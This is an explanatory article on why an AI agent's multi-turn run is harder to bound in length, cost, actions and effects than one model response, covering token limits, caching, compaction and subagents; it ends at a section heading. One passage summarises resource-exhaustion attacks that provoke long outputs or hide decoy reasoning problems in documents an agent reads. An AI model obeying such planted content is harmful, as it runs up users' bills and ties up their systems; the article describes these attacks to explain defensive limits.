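# Why an AI agent's run is harder to bound than a single model response

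## Model responses, agent runs and what it means to bound them

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. The model generates a request for an operation, such as running a command or fetching a web page. The program performs the operation and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model generates an answer with no further request. The same model can answer once and stop, as it does in a simple chat. The caller can set a maximum length for that single answer in advance, and nothing outside the conversation changes while the model generates it. An agent's run has no maximum length, and its operations can change things outside the conversation, unless someone adds limits on both.

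### Tokens, responses and the context window

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters of English and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. The exact split depends on the model and on small details of the text, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. Model providers charge by the token, usually more for output (what the model generates) than for input (what the caller sends). Many models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. OpenAI bills these as output, although users do not see them as answer text. "Response" here means everything the model generates in one call, including the reasoning and any tool requests, so a response can be long even when the answer is one line.

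The context window is the most text that a model can take into account in one call. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls and the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The response has its own limit of at most 128,000 tokens on these models, which the caller can lower.

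### Tool calls and the agent loop

Without tools, a model produces only text. To connect it to anything else, a developer adds descriptions of tools to the request, each with a name and the arguments that the tool takes. The model can then generate a tool call, a structured piece of text that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that other software, not the model, has to perform the operation and return the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives a small example in which one tool call takes two model responses. The developer's program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a description of a weather function, and the model responds with a call to that function. The program runs the function and sends a second request containing everything so far plus the function's output, and the model answers that it is 25°C.

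By default, an agent repeats this cycle until the model produces a response that ends the run, so the number of repetitions isn't fixed beforehand. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt. If the response contains a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. If the response contains only a message for the user, the loop ends. According to *Running agents*, the documentation for OpenAI's kit for building agents, a response there is also final if it contains text of the expected type and no tool calls.

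The context window does not end a run either. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, possibly enough to fill the window. Codex avoids this by compaction, replacing the accumulated history with a shorter version so that the run can continue. A million-token window strictly limits a single response, but a run can go through several windows' worth of text.

Anthropic and OpenAI often use the word "turn" differently. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for developers, Anthropic uses it for one pass through the loop, meaning one response plus the execution of any tool calls it contains. OpenAI often uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final message, although the "max_turns" setting in its own kit limits passes through the loop. Below, a turn is one pass, and a run is everything from the user's message to the agent's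 final message. Counting requests is not a reliable way to count turns, because Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for some tools, including web search, so one request from a customer's program can set off several searches before an answer comes back.

### One task, done twice

Suppose a programmer's code fails a test, which is a short piece of code that checks whether other code behaves as intended. In the single-response version, she copies the code, the test and the error message into a chat window and asks for a fix. The model generates a corrected function, perhaps with an explanation, and stops without changing her files. The suggestion may be wrong, so she has to paste it in and run the test herself. All the model's input was available before she sent the request, so she could have counted the input tokens in advance, and the response could not have exceeded its limit.

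Anthropic describes an agent's version of the task, in which the instruction is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a code file) and the run takes four turns.

| Turn | New in the model's input | What the model generates | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The instruction | A call to run the tests | Runs them; three fail |
| 2 | The test output, with three failures | Calls to read auth.ts and the file of tests | Returns the contents of both files |
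| 3 | The contents of both files | A call to edit auth.ts and a call to run the tests again | Changes the file and runs the tests; all three pass |
| 4 | The results of the edit and of the second test run | A message that the bug is fixed | Ends the loop |

The input to turn 2 did not exist when the programmer typed her instruction. The program produced the failure messages by running the tests, and their content and length depended on the code and the machine it ran on. Both files in turn 3's input were already on the disk, but the model's calls in turn 2 determined whether it would receive them, and whether it would receive six other files as well. Turn 4's input was the result of testing code that the model had written in turn 3. If one test had still failed, the fourth response would probably have been another edit, and the run would have continued to a fifth and a sixth turn. Anthropic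 expects a question about which files a folder contains to take two or three turns, and a request to restructure a module and update its tests to take dozens of tool calls.

A process can be bounded in advance even if some of its input is unknown at the start. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a post from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the developer's code sets the path that the model calls follow. One example is a workflow that writes marketing copy in one call and translates it in the next. The input to the translation call does not exist at the start, but the developer can still calculate a maximum for the whole workflow, because there are only two calls, each has an output limit, and the second receives no more copy than the first can generate. The developer cannot do this for the agent that fixes the tests, because the number of calls is open and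 much of each new input comes from files and test programs, to which the model's output limit does not apply.

That openness is also the reason to use an agent. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where it is "difficult or impossible to predict the required number of steps", and workflows for well-defined tasks, where workflows are more predictable. A developer who can specify the steps in advance is often better off with a workflow.

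### From ReAct to commercial agents

In *ReAct*, an early and influential version of the loop, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and the observations that the actions returned. To answer questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. The researchers already capped the number of steps, and the model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop on whatever goal the user typed in, with access to the web and to files. In "continuous mode", the user did not have to authorise its actions. The project's notes, reproduced in the forum post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, warned that in this mode the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually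 authorise". AutoGPT did tend to get stuck repeating the same subtask, and users paid for every call. Commercial products followed, including OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, in January 2025, and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic advertises the earlier Claude Fable 5 for tasks that last for days.

### Length, actions and effects

The AutoGPT warning raises two concerns, that the program will not stop and that it will do something its user would have refused. "Bounding an agent" can refer to either. For the first, it means limiting a run's length and cost, measured in turns, tokens, hours or dollars. For the second, it can mean limiting the agent's actions, which are the tool calls the program will carry out, or its effects, which are the changes it leaves outside the conversation, such as a deleted file, a sent email or a rented server.

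A bound on the length of a run is a poor guide to its effects. An agent limited to one turn can delete a folder in that turn, while an agent that can only read files may run for a thousand turns with no effect other than a higher bill.

Actions and effects are easier to mix up. A developer can decide exactly which commands may run and still not know what they will do. Anthropic lets developers approve commands by pattern, and its sample pattern approves every command that begins with "npm", the standard tool for managing JavaScript packages. That covers "npm test", the command in the four-turn run, and also "npm publish", which uploads a package to a registry where other people can install it. Even "npm test" only starts whatever script the project's developers have put under that name. That script might compare a few numbers, or it might empty a database first.

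A single response without tools involves almost no actions or effects. A reader may follow bad advice, and the programmer may paste in broken code, but they decide to do so after seeing the complete response. Bolin points out that a coding agent's output is not limited to its closing message, and that the main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. The agent has already made those changes by the time the message arrives. Yao and colleagues' question-answering agent was nevertheless tightly bounded in every sense, since it took only a handful of steps and had three permitted actions, none of which could alter a page on Wikipedia.

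### Limits and forecasts

A limit is a restriction that a person or software imposes on a run, such as halting it after 20 turns. A forecast is an estimate of what the run will use, and the run continues even if the estimate is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because each may be just a number of tokens or dollars attached to a task before it starts.

A limit on a single response works well without any forecast of its length. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If the programmer sends 5,000 tokens of code and error messages and caps the response at 4,000 tokens, the input costs 4 cents and the output at most 16. She does not know whether the response will take 300 tokens or 3,000, and OpenAI cautions that a count of the input does not predict the output, but the total cannot exceed 20 cents. Even the largest response the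 model allows, with 872,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, costs about $12 at these prices.

A limit on a run can be as firm as a limit on a response, but it is harder to set well. Anthropic observes that a cap of two turns would have stopped the four-turn run before the edit. The programmer would have paid for a test run and two file reads and still had broken code. A cap of three would have left her with working code, an error report and no closing message. A capped response can also break off too early, but she would lose a few cents and could ask again, with her files untouched.

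Anyone who sets a limit on a run wants a forecast to base it on. Yao and colleagues had good evidence for theirs. They allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because they found that more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer on the first set took seven steps, and 1.33% of those on the second took five. They could measure this because they had many short questions of the same type. Nobody has such a record for "improve this codebase", Anthropic's example of an instruction that can lead an agent without limits to run for a long time.

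A developer can easily bound the length, cost, actions and effects of one response. Which of these are still easy to bound for a run, and which must the developer forecast instead?

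## How the length of a single response is limited

The programmer could cap the response at 4,000 tokens without predicting its length because a language model generates text one token at a time, and the software running it can stop after any token.

### From one token to the next

At each step the model reads all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the text has no natural end, a token limit can stop it. Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a widely used open-source library for running models, gives an example in which a small model continues the text "A sequence of numbers: 1, 2". The model counted to 5 under the library's default limit and to 16 under a limit of 50 tokens.

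Most responses do have a natural end. The vocabulary includes an end marker, a special token that models learn in training to generate when a response is complete. The marker stops nothing by itself, so the software has to look for it. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, a short function runs after every new token and makes these checks in order:

1. If the newest token is the end marker, the response is finished.
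2. If the newest token is on a list of other stop tokens that came with the request, the response is finished.
3. If the response has reached the output limit M, or the prompt and response together have filled the context window, the response ends and the server records that length was the reason.
4. Otherwise the server generates another token.

Callers can also supply a stop sequence, a piece of text rather than a single token. An older version of vLLM's stop checker searches the output for the sequence and cuts the response there. An OpenAI help page gives the example "6.", which would end a numbered list after its fifth item. Newer vLLM code can also detect when the latest tokens in a response keep repeating a pattern.

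All of these checks except the length check depend on what the model generates. If the model never generates the end marker or a stop sequence, only the length check will stop it. A simple configuration error can cause this. According to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a guide for developers who train their own models, only the maximum length stops generation if the settings don't specify an end marker.

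### Why the model cannot exceed the limit

The server checks length by comparing the number of tokens generated so far with M, and it stores both numbers outside the model. A user can ask for 10,000 words, and the model can write that it will ignore all limits, but neither affects the check. When the count reaches M, the server stops running the model. The limit would hold even if the model had no information about it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes max_tokens, its name for M, as a hard cap that Claude never generates past.

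Other controls on length are weaker because they depend on the model to follow them. A caller can ask for a 50-word summary, or choose a lower "effort" setting to make the model reason less. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance that does not guarantee a token count, and OpenAI describes its "verbosity" setting in similar terms. Some older Claude models accept a separate budget for reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target and max_tokens as the ceiling on total output. Anthropic also offers an advisory budget for a whole run, which the model can exceed.

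The limit holds only if the server's software enforces it. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *`max_output_tokens` isn't respected when using `gemini-2.5-flash` model*, users reported that the service did not apply their limits. One had asked for a fun fact about the Roman Empire in at most 20 tokens, and the service recorded a normal stop instead of a length cut. The fault is probably in the service, since the model has no access to the counter. A caller who uses somebody else's server has to trust it to enforce the limit, or compare the reported token counts with the limit afterwards.

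### The most that one response can cost

As with the programmer's request, the maximum output cost is M multiplied by the price per output token. The table shows this cost for responses of 128,000 tokens, the maximum output listed for these models in Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model and conditions | Price per million output tokens | Maximum output cost of one response |
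| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, lowest price | $0.50 | $0.064 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $5.12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $6.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt above 272,000 tokens | $75 | $9.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $80 | $10.24 |

The caller knows which row applies before generation starts, because it depends on the model, the chosen speed and the length of the prompt. A company that sends Claude Fable 5.2 1,000 requests a day, with no tools, therefore knows that the output will cost at most $5,120 a day. Few responses will reach the limit, so the real bill should be far lower.

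### Truncated answers

The server cuts off a response at the limit whether or not the text makes sense at that point. In another of Hugging Face's examples, a model has 50 tokens to explain, as a pirate, how many cats it takes to change a light bulb. Its answer describes the first cat climbing the ladder and stops at "Then, with".

A program might not notice that a response is incomplete, as a person would, so providers report why each response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for a natural end, a stop sequence, the output limit and a full context window, and tells developers to check the value every time. This matters most when a response is cut off inside a tool call, because an incomplete command is useless to the program that has to execute it. Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher limit, and the caller then pays for both attempts.

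When a partial answer is ordinary text, the program can instead send it back and ask the model to continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's sample code does this with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and at most three attempts, so the finished answer can be as long as 12,288 tokens. The bound on the whole answer is therefore M times the maximum number of attempts, and it exists only because the programmer also limited the attempts.

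### Reasoning tokens and the output limit

Reasoning counts towards the limit at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Before reasoning models, a caller could treat the limit as the maximum length of the visible answer. OpenAI renamed the setting when it released its o1 models, because the old name had covered both the tokens generated and the tokens returned, and the two numbers were no longer equal. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty explained for the company that "we generate more tokens than we return", and that some customers' programs might rely on the two being the same.

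A response can therefore reach its limit before the visible answer begins. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a caller may then pay for the input and the reasoning and receive no visible text. A developer documented such a case in *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. Google's models have done the same. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to emphasise the importance of "API compliance" in at most 100 tokens and got an empty string. The service counted 109 tokens in total, 10 of them in the prompt, so the model had generated 99.

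It is hard to predict how much room a response will need. OpenAI reports that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and recommends that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer together. An example on its help page about response length leaves much less room, with a limit of 120 tokens for a GPT-5 summary of about 80 words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 80 words take about 107 tokens, which leaves about 13 for reasoning.

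This loosens the bound. Suppose a developer wants answers of about 100 tokens from GPT-6 Astra, which cost half a cent each in visible output. If she follows the advice and allows 25,000 tokens, the output of one response can cost up to $1.25, or 250 times as much. That is still a firm maximum, but it is a poor guide to what she will spend. For the highest effort settings, Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a limit of at least 64,000 tokens, which is $2.56 of output from Claude Fable 5.2.

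She could lower the effort setting instead of raising the limit. Anthropic suggests choosing based on whether the truncated responses needed their reasoning, which she can judge only by reading some of them.

### Length and content

A limit of M tokens barely restricts the content of a response. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V possibilities for each token, so there are V^M sequences of length M. Shorter responses add very little to the total. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models has about 128,000 tokens, which allows around 10^51 responses of ten tokens. For the programmer's limit of 4,000 tokens, the number of possible responses has about 20,400 digits. Cutting the limit to 2,000 leaves a number with about 10,200 digits. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but there are still far too many intelligible ones for anyone to list and inspect beforehand.

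To rule out harmful responses by length alone, a developer would have to set M below the length of the shortest harmful response, which may be a single token. "Yes" is a dangerous answer to "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?", and a command that deletes all of a user's files fits in a few tokens.

A tight limit can make an answer harmful. Suppose the full response would have been "You can take these two medicines together unless you have kidney disease." If the limit falls after "together", the reader gets what looks like a complete sentence, without the warning. The program can detect the cut by checking the recorded stop reason.

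### Checking a response before anyone receives it

A developer can wait until a response is complete and then check its content. If the response contains no tool calls, the developer's program can hold it back while a person reads it, another model looks for dangerous instructions, or a test program runs any code in it. If the response fails the check, the program discards it, and the developer has lost only time and the price of the tokens. The check may still reach the wrong verdict, but it has access to everything the reader would receive.

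Many products give up some of this protection for speed by streaming the response, which means displaying it as the model generates it. Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that look for prohibited content, can stop a streamed response partway, but the reader may have already seen the beginning. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that the customer pays for the output up to that point. Under its terms for Claude Fable 5, AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also charges for tokens generated before a classifier stops a response, but a request blocked before generation is free. A check on a partial response is also weaker, because the harmful part may come later.

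Anthropic's Python library requires streaming for output limits above about 21,000 tokens, but the developer's program does not have to stream the response to the user. It can collect the pieces, check them, and release them together, though the user then has to wait for the whole response.

This kind of check covers less when the model uses tools. Any web searches the provider's servers ran while generating the response have already happened by the time the text arrives. If the response ends in a tool call, the developer's program can inspect the call before executing it, but not the result, which does not exist yet.

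### Attacks that inflate one response

Because the counter works the same way whatever the response contains, it also stops responses that an attacker has made long to run up the victim's bill or tie up its computers. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods from earlier research. Engorgio and Auto-DoS use prompts that provoke very long answers, often off-topic. Overthink is harder to notice, because the attacker hides decoy reasoning problems in a document that the model will consult. The model generates a lot of extra reasoning but still gives the right answer.

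None of these attacks can get more than M tokens out of a response. Zhou and colleagues set M at 16,384 in their experiments, and a response of that length costs about 66 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price. A developer can lower M to reduce this cost, but that risks truncating legitimate answers. Their own attack uses an agent's tools to make the agent take extra turns. Over n turns the agent can output up to nM tokens, and the output limit doesn't restrict n.

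## How tokens accumulate when a model runs in a loop

If an agent takes n turns and each response is limited to M tokens, the agent generates at most nM tokens, so the total has no maximum unless n does. The programmer's test-fixing run took four turns, so with her limit of 4,000 tokens it could have generated at most 16,000, which would cost 64 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price. She could only work this out afterwards, because nothing fixed the number of turns at four.

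If a run is capped at n turns and each response at M tokens, the run can output at most nM tokens, though it usually outputs far fewer. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of how well agents program game logic, Claude Opus 5 averaged 52.5 turns and 74,000 output tokens per task. With a limit of 128,000 tokens per response, nM for that many turns is 6.7 million. The bound also excludes input, which came to about 5.4 million tokens per task, 73 times the output.

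### Rereading the history

A language model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the agent's program sends the whole history with each call. The model therefore processes the original instruction on every turn and the first tool result on every turn after the first.

Suppose that the first call has L tokens of input, made up of the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Suppose also that each turn adds g tokens, counting both the response and the tool results. The calls then have these inputs:

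1. The first call reads L tokens.
2. The second reads L + g.
3. The third reads L + 2g.
4. The nth reads L + (n−1)g.

The total input is the sum of the column. L appears n times, and g appears 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n−1) = n(n−1)/2 times, which gives nL + g·n(n−1)/2. The second term grows with the square of n, so on a long run it outweighs the first.

If L = 10,000 and g = 2,000, a 50-turn run processes 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens. A 100-turn run processes 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.9 million, so doubling the turns multiplies the input by about 3.7. The conversation only about doubles in length, from 108,000 tokens at the last call of the shorter run to 208,000 at the last call of the longer one.

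A small change in n causes a proportionally larger change in input. Cutting the longer run from 100 turns to 90 reduces its input by 18%, to 8.9 million tokens. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson estimates that 10% fewer turns would cut the cost of a similar session by around 16%.

Real turns don't all add the same number of tokens, and a large addition raises the total more when it comes early. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation for forecasting. If an agent opens a 30,000-token log file on turn 5 of 100, the 95 later calls all include it, which adds 2.85 million tokens to the total. Opening the same file on turn 95 adds 150,000. Two runs with the same number of turns and the same tool results can therefore have different totals.

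Token counts for agents are hard to compare because some include the rereading and others don't. Anthropic's advisory budget for a whole run counts each token once, when it first appears. In Anthropic's example, an agent audits code for security problems in three requests of about 20, 7,800 and 13,000 tokens, or about 20,820 tokens of input in total. The budget counts 19,000 tokens of new material, including the final report. The two counts are close because the run is short. For the 100-turn run above, the budget would count about 200,000 tokens, compared with 10.9 million tokens of input.

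### Prompt caching

Nearly all the input to a late call is identical to the input to the call before it. Prompt caching lets the provider avoid processing that input again. The server stores the results of processing a prompt, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server resumes from the end of the stored part. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, writing new input to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, where a million tokens cost $8 as ordinary input, $10 to write and $0.20 to read.

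The table applies these prices to the same example, with L = 10,000 and g = 2,000. It covers input only, and the cached figures hold only if all the earlier history is in the cache for every call.

| Turns | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Rereading as a share of the cached cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $23.60 | $1.65 | 34% |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $87.20 | $4.22 | 51% |
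| 200 | 41.8 million | $334.40 | $12.36 | 67% |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,308.80 | $40.64 | 80% |

At 100 turns, caching cuts the input bill by about 95%. The bill still grows faster than the number of turns, more than tripling between 200 and 400 turns. Caching lowers the price of each reread but not the number of rereads, so the squared term remains with a smaller multiplier. Bolin describes the computation as linear when the cache works, because the server can reuse its earlier calculations, but the customer still pays a little for every cached token on every call.

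The small charges for rereading cached input add up. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington collection of real Claude Code and Codex sessions, cached rereading accounts for 58.6% of spending, new input for 30.5% and output for 11.0%. These figures use July 2026 prices, with cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal rate, so the cached share would be lower on Claude Fable 5.2. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* follows a single coding conversation that cost $12.93. Cache reads made up half the cost by 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end.

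The savings also depend on how soon the next call comes. Anthropic's cache keeps an entry for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If the agent runs a test suite that takes ten minutes, the entry expires and the next call has to write the whole history to the cache again. On turn 100 of the example, that costs $2.08 instead of about 6 cents. *TokTier* (2026) found that in the TraceLab sessions, an average of 96% of the input came from the cache when less than a minute had passed since the previous step, and 17% when more than an hour had passed. Customers can choose a one-hour lifetime, but then each write costs twice the normal input price.

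A change near the start of the prompt, even to a timestamp, also makes the cache unusable for everything after it. Bolin recalls a bug in Codex that caused cache misses by listing the available tools in an inconsistent order.

A developer who wants a guaranteed maximum cost therefore can't count on the caching discount. Caching makes the likely bill far smaller, but if every call in the 100-turn run missed the cache and had to write its full input to the cache, the input would cost $109, a quarter more than the $87.20 it would cost with caching turned off.

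### Compaction

Without compaction, the run would eventually end because its history would fill the context window. In the example, a window of one million tokens fills after 495 turns, by which time the model has read about 250 million tokens in total. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the provider then rejects the next request and the session stalls.

Compaction prevents this. When the history passes a chosen length, a model summarizes the older part, and the next call receives the summary instead. Docker's agent software does this by default at 90% of the window. Many developers have reason to compact sooner, because Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality falls as a conversation grows.

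Compaction also changes how total input grows. Anthropic's *壓縮*, a Chinese edition of its compaction guide, describes a feature whose early version compacted at 150,000 tokens by default. Suppose a run uses that threshold and resumes from 20,000 tokens each time. At 2,000 tokens a turn, the history takes 65 turns to reach the threshold again, and the calls along the way read 84,000 tokens on average. The total input over n turns is then roughly 84,000n tokens, plus a little for writing the summaries. A run of 1,000 turns reads about 84 million tokens. Without compaction, it would read more than a billion and need a context window large enough to hold the full history.

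The input now grows in proportion to the number of turns, but nothing forces the run to end. The same run could continue for 10,000 turns and use 840 million tokens without filling the window. The window still limits the size of each call, which gives a crude bound for the whole run. One response from Claude Fable 5.2 with the largest possible input and output costs about $12 without caching, so n turns cost at most about $12n. For 100 turns that is $1,200, compared with $4.22 for input in the example with caching. Like nM, this bound limits the whole run only if someone sets a limit on n.

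The summary can also omit important details, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a run may be lost during compaction. Suppose a user begins with "Fix the tests, but don't change the database", and the summary records only that the agent is fixing tests. Later calls don't contain the restriction, so the model can't follow it. Anthropic lets developers keep the most recent turns word for word, but this doesn't preserve an instruction given at the start. To help preserve such instructions, developers can write their own prompt for the summary or put lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request.

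Checking what a summary has kept can be difficult. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot read all of it. A limit stated only in the conversation may disappear partway through a long run. Compaction does not affect a limit enforced by the surrounding software, such as a block on database commands.

Details missing from the summary can also increase token use. If the summary drops the contents of a file that the agent still needs, the agent has to open the file again. The summary is also new text, so the server can't read it from the cache on the first call that includes it.

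### Subagents

An agent can also keep its history short by giving part of the work to a subagent, which runs its own loop with its own context window and returns only its final response. Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens of history and needs 20 turns to search a large codebase. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the main agent would process 2.38 million input tokens to do the search itself. A subagent that starts with 10,000 tokens would process 580,000 over the same 20 turns, and the main agent's later calls wouldn't have to include the full search results.

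One subagent can make a run cheaper, but the number of agents can grow quickly. If every agent starts b others, down to a depth of d levels below the main agent, the total is 1 + b + b² + … + b^d, which equals (b^(d+1)−1)/(b−1) when b is greater than 1. With b = 5 and d = 3, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each takes 50 turns with the same L and g as before, they read 460 million tokens in total. With caching on Claude Fable 5.2, the input costs about $257, compared with $1.65 for a single agent.

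Depth has the larger effect. JessYT's *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* reports that a June 2026 release of Claude Code raised the maximum depth from one level to five. With b = 5, that raises the total from 6 agents to 3,906. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of one for Codex and advises developers to keep it unless they specifically need more, because at greater depths a vague instruction to delegate can set off repeated rounds of new agents.

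The formula gives a maximum only if b counts all the subagents that an agent starts during its run. Software often limits how many can be active at once instead. OpenClaw, for example, allows each agent five active subagents by default. An agent can start five, wait for them to finish and start five more, so the total again depends on how many turns the agent takes.

Subagents also repeat one another's reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a system in which a parent agent writes a script that starts many subagents, and it identifies their rereading of a shared document as the main recurring cost. If 156 agents each receive the same 100,000-token document, their first calls alone read 15.6 million tokens. Caching could make most of this reading cheap, but a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response has begun, so subagents that all start at once will miss the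 cache. To avoid this, the program has to start one subagent first and hold the others back until its response begins.

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 166 workplace tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. Each model did the tasks once as a single agent and once as a main agent that could choose to start subagents. The subagents could not start others, but up to 128 could run at once, and each could take 100 steps. One full batch would have brought the total to 129 agents, including the main one, and the main agent could start several batches.

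The actual increase in cost was much smaller. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol delegated and completed, it cost about 2.6 times as much as it did working alone, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 1.9 times as much. Kimi K3 cost slightly less with subagents and solved more tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents on 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers thought one agent could handle efficiently, while Kimi K3 did so on 16.8%.

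Better delegation did not necessarily save money. When Ding and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model their own plan for dividing up each task, it cost about 3.2 times as much as a single agent and solved about as many tasks, though in fewer sequential steps. These ratios are averages over one set of tasks, and the setup would not have stopped an agent from starting a full batch on the next task.

A developer who checks only the main agent's usage can miss most of the tokens in a run. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of agents that manage teams of subagents, the subagents accounted for most of the tokens. The basic usage figure in Anthropic's Agent SDK covers only the main loop, so developers have to read a separate field for the total. The SDK's spending cap, however, includes subagents.

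The largest projects combine many agents with many turns. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a program that translates C code into machine instructions, using nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, or about $10 a session. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days and generated about six billion output tokens. With a limit of 128,000 tokens per response, that output requires at least 46,875 responses, and it alone would cost $240,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price.

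## What decides when a run stops, and why some runs do not

With caching, the input for the example run costs $4.22 at 100 turns and $40.64 at 400, so the bill depends heavily on when the agent stops. In most agent software, the model's output determines when that happens.

### The usual stopping rule

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 widely used agent frameworks, the programs that run the loop and carry out the tool calls, determine whether to take another turn. The frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic stop when a response contains no tool call, as in the four-turn run. Hugging Face's smolagents requires the model to call a special tool named final_answer to end the run. Some frameworks combine a signal from the model, which ends ordinary runs, with their own rules for ending broken ones.

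A rule of this kind checks the form of a response, not whether the task is finished. If the model generates "Next I'll run the tests" but no tool call, the run ends before the tests have run. If the model generates "Everything is fixed" along with another call to the test program, the run continues.

Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a guide to another framework, lists other ways for a run to end: a stop sequence, a safety filter, a cancellation from outside, or a response that reaches its output limit, which ends the run with an error. A failing tool does not end the run, because the software passes the error message to the model like any other result so that the model can try something else. An agent that stopped at the first error would be easy to bound but not very useful, since commands and file names are often wrong the first time.

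The length of a run therefore depends on the model, the results it receives and what goes wrong. In the guide's example, an agent looks for security flaws in a codebase. It lists the files, opens the main program and then the database module, finds a flaw there and searches for other code that uses the faulty function. The search finds 12 places, and the agent gives its report in its fifth response. If the database module had contained a second flaw, the agent would probably have made another search, and nobody could have known whether it would need one before it opened the module.

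*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an exit and a bound. A loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools has an exit but no bound, because nothing guarantees that the run will reach the exit. Suppose each response has a 5% chance of containing no tool call. The average run then takes 20 turns, and the chance that a run is still going after n turns is 0.95^n, which is 36% after 20 turns and 0.6% after 100. This chance never reaches zero, so there is no maximum run length, although only about one run in 28,500 would last more than 200 turns.

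Extremely long runs can be much more common than they would be if the chance of stopping were the same on every turn, because that chance depends on the run's history. A history full of failed attempts can make another failed attempt the most likely continuation.

### What a few stuck runs do to the average

Suppose 98% of an agent's runs take 20 turns and the other 2% get stuck and continue until the software stops them at 1,000. The average is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 39.6 turns, almost twice the length of a normal run. The stuck runs contribute 20 of the 39.6, or about half the turns the developer pays for.

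With a cap of C turns, the average is 19.6 + 0.02C, so it depends on the cap as well as on the agent.

| Cap on turns | Average turns per run | Share of turns in stuck runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 21.6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 39.6 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 219.6 | 91% |

If there is no cap and the stuck runs never recover, the average run length is infinite. The median is 20 turns in every case, so a developer who looks only at typical runs will not notice the problem.

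The stuck runs take an even larger share of the tokens. With the earlier figures of 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per turn, a 20-turn run uses 580,000 input tokens, while a 1,000-turn run with compaction uses about 84 million. The 2% of runs that get stuck would then account for about three quarters of all input tokens.

Testing can easily miss runs that get stuck. If 2% of runs get stuck and the developer tries the agent 20 times before releasing it, there is a two-in-three chance that she sees none of them. If customers then start 1,000 runs a day, about 20 a day will get stuck.

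### How often agents fail to stop

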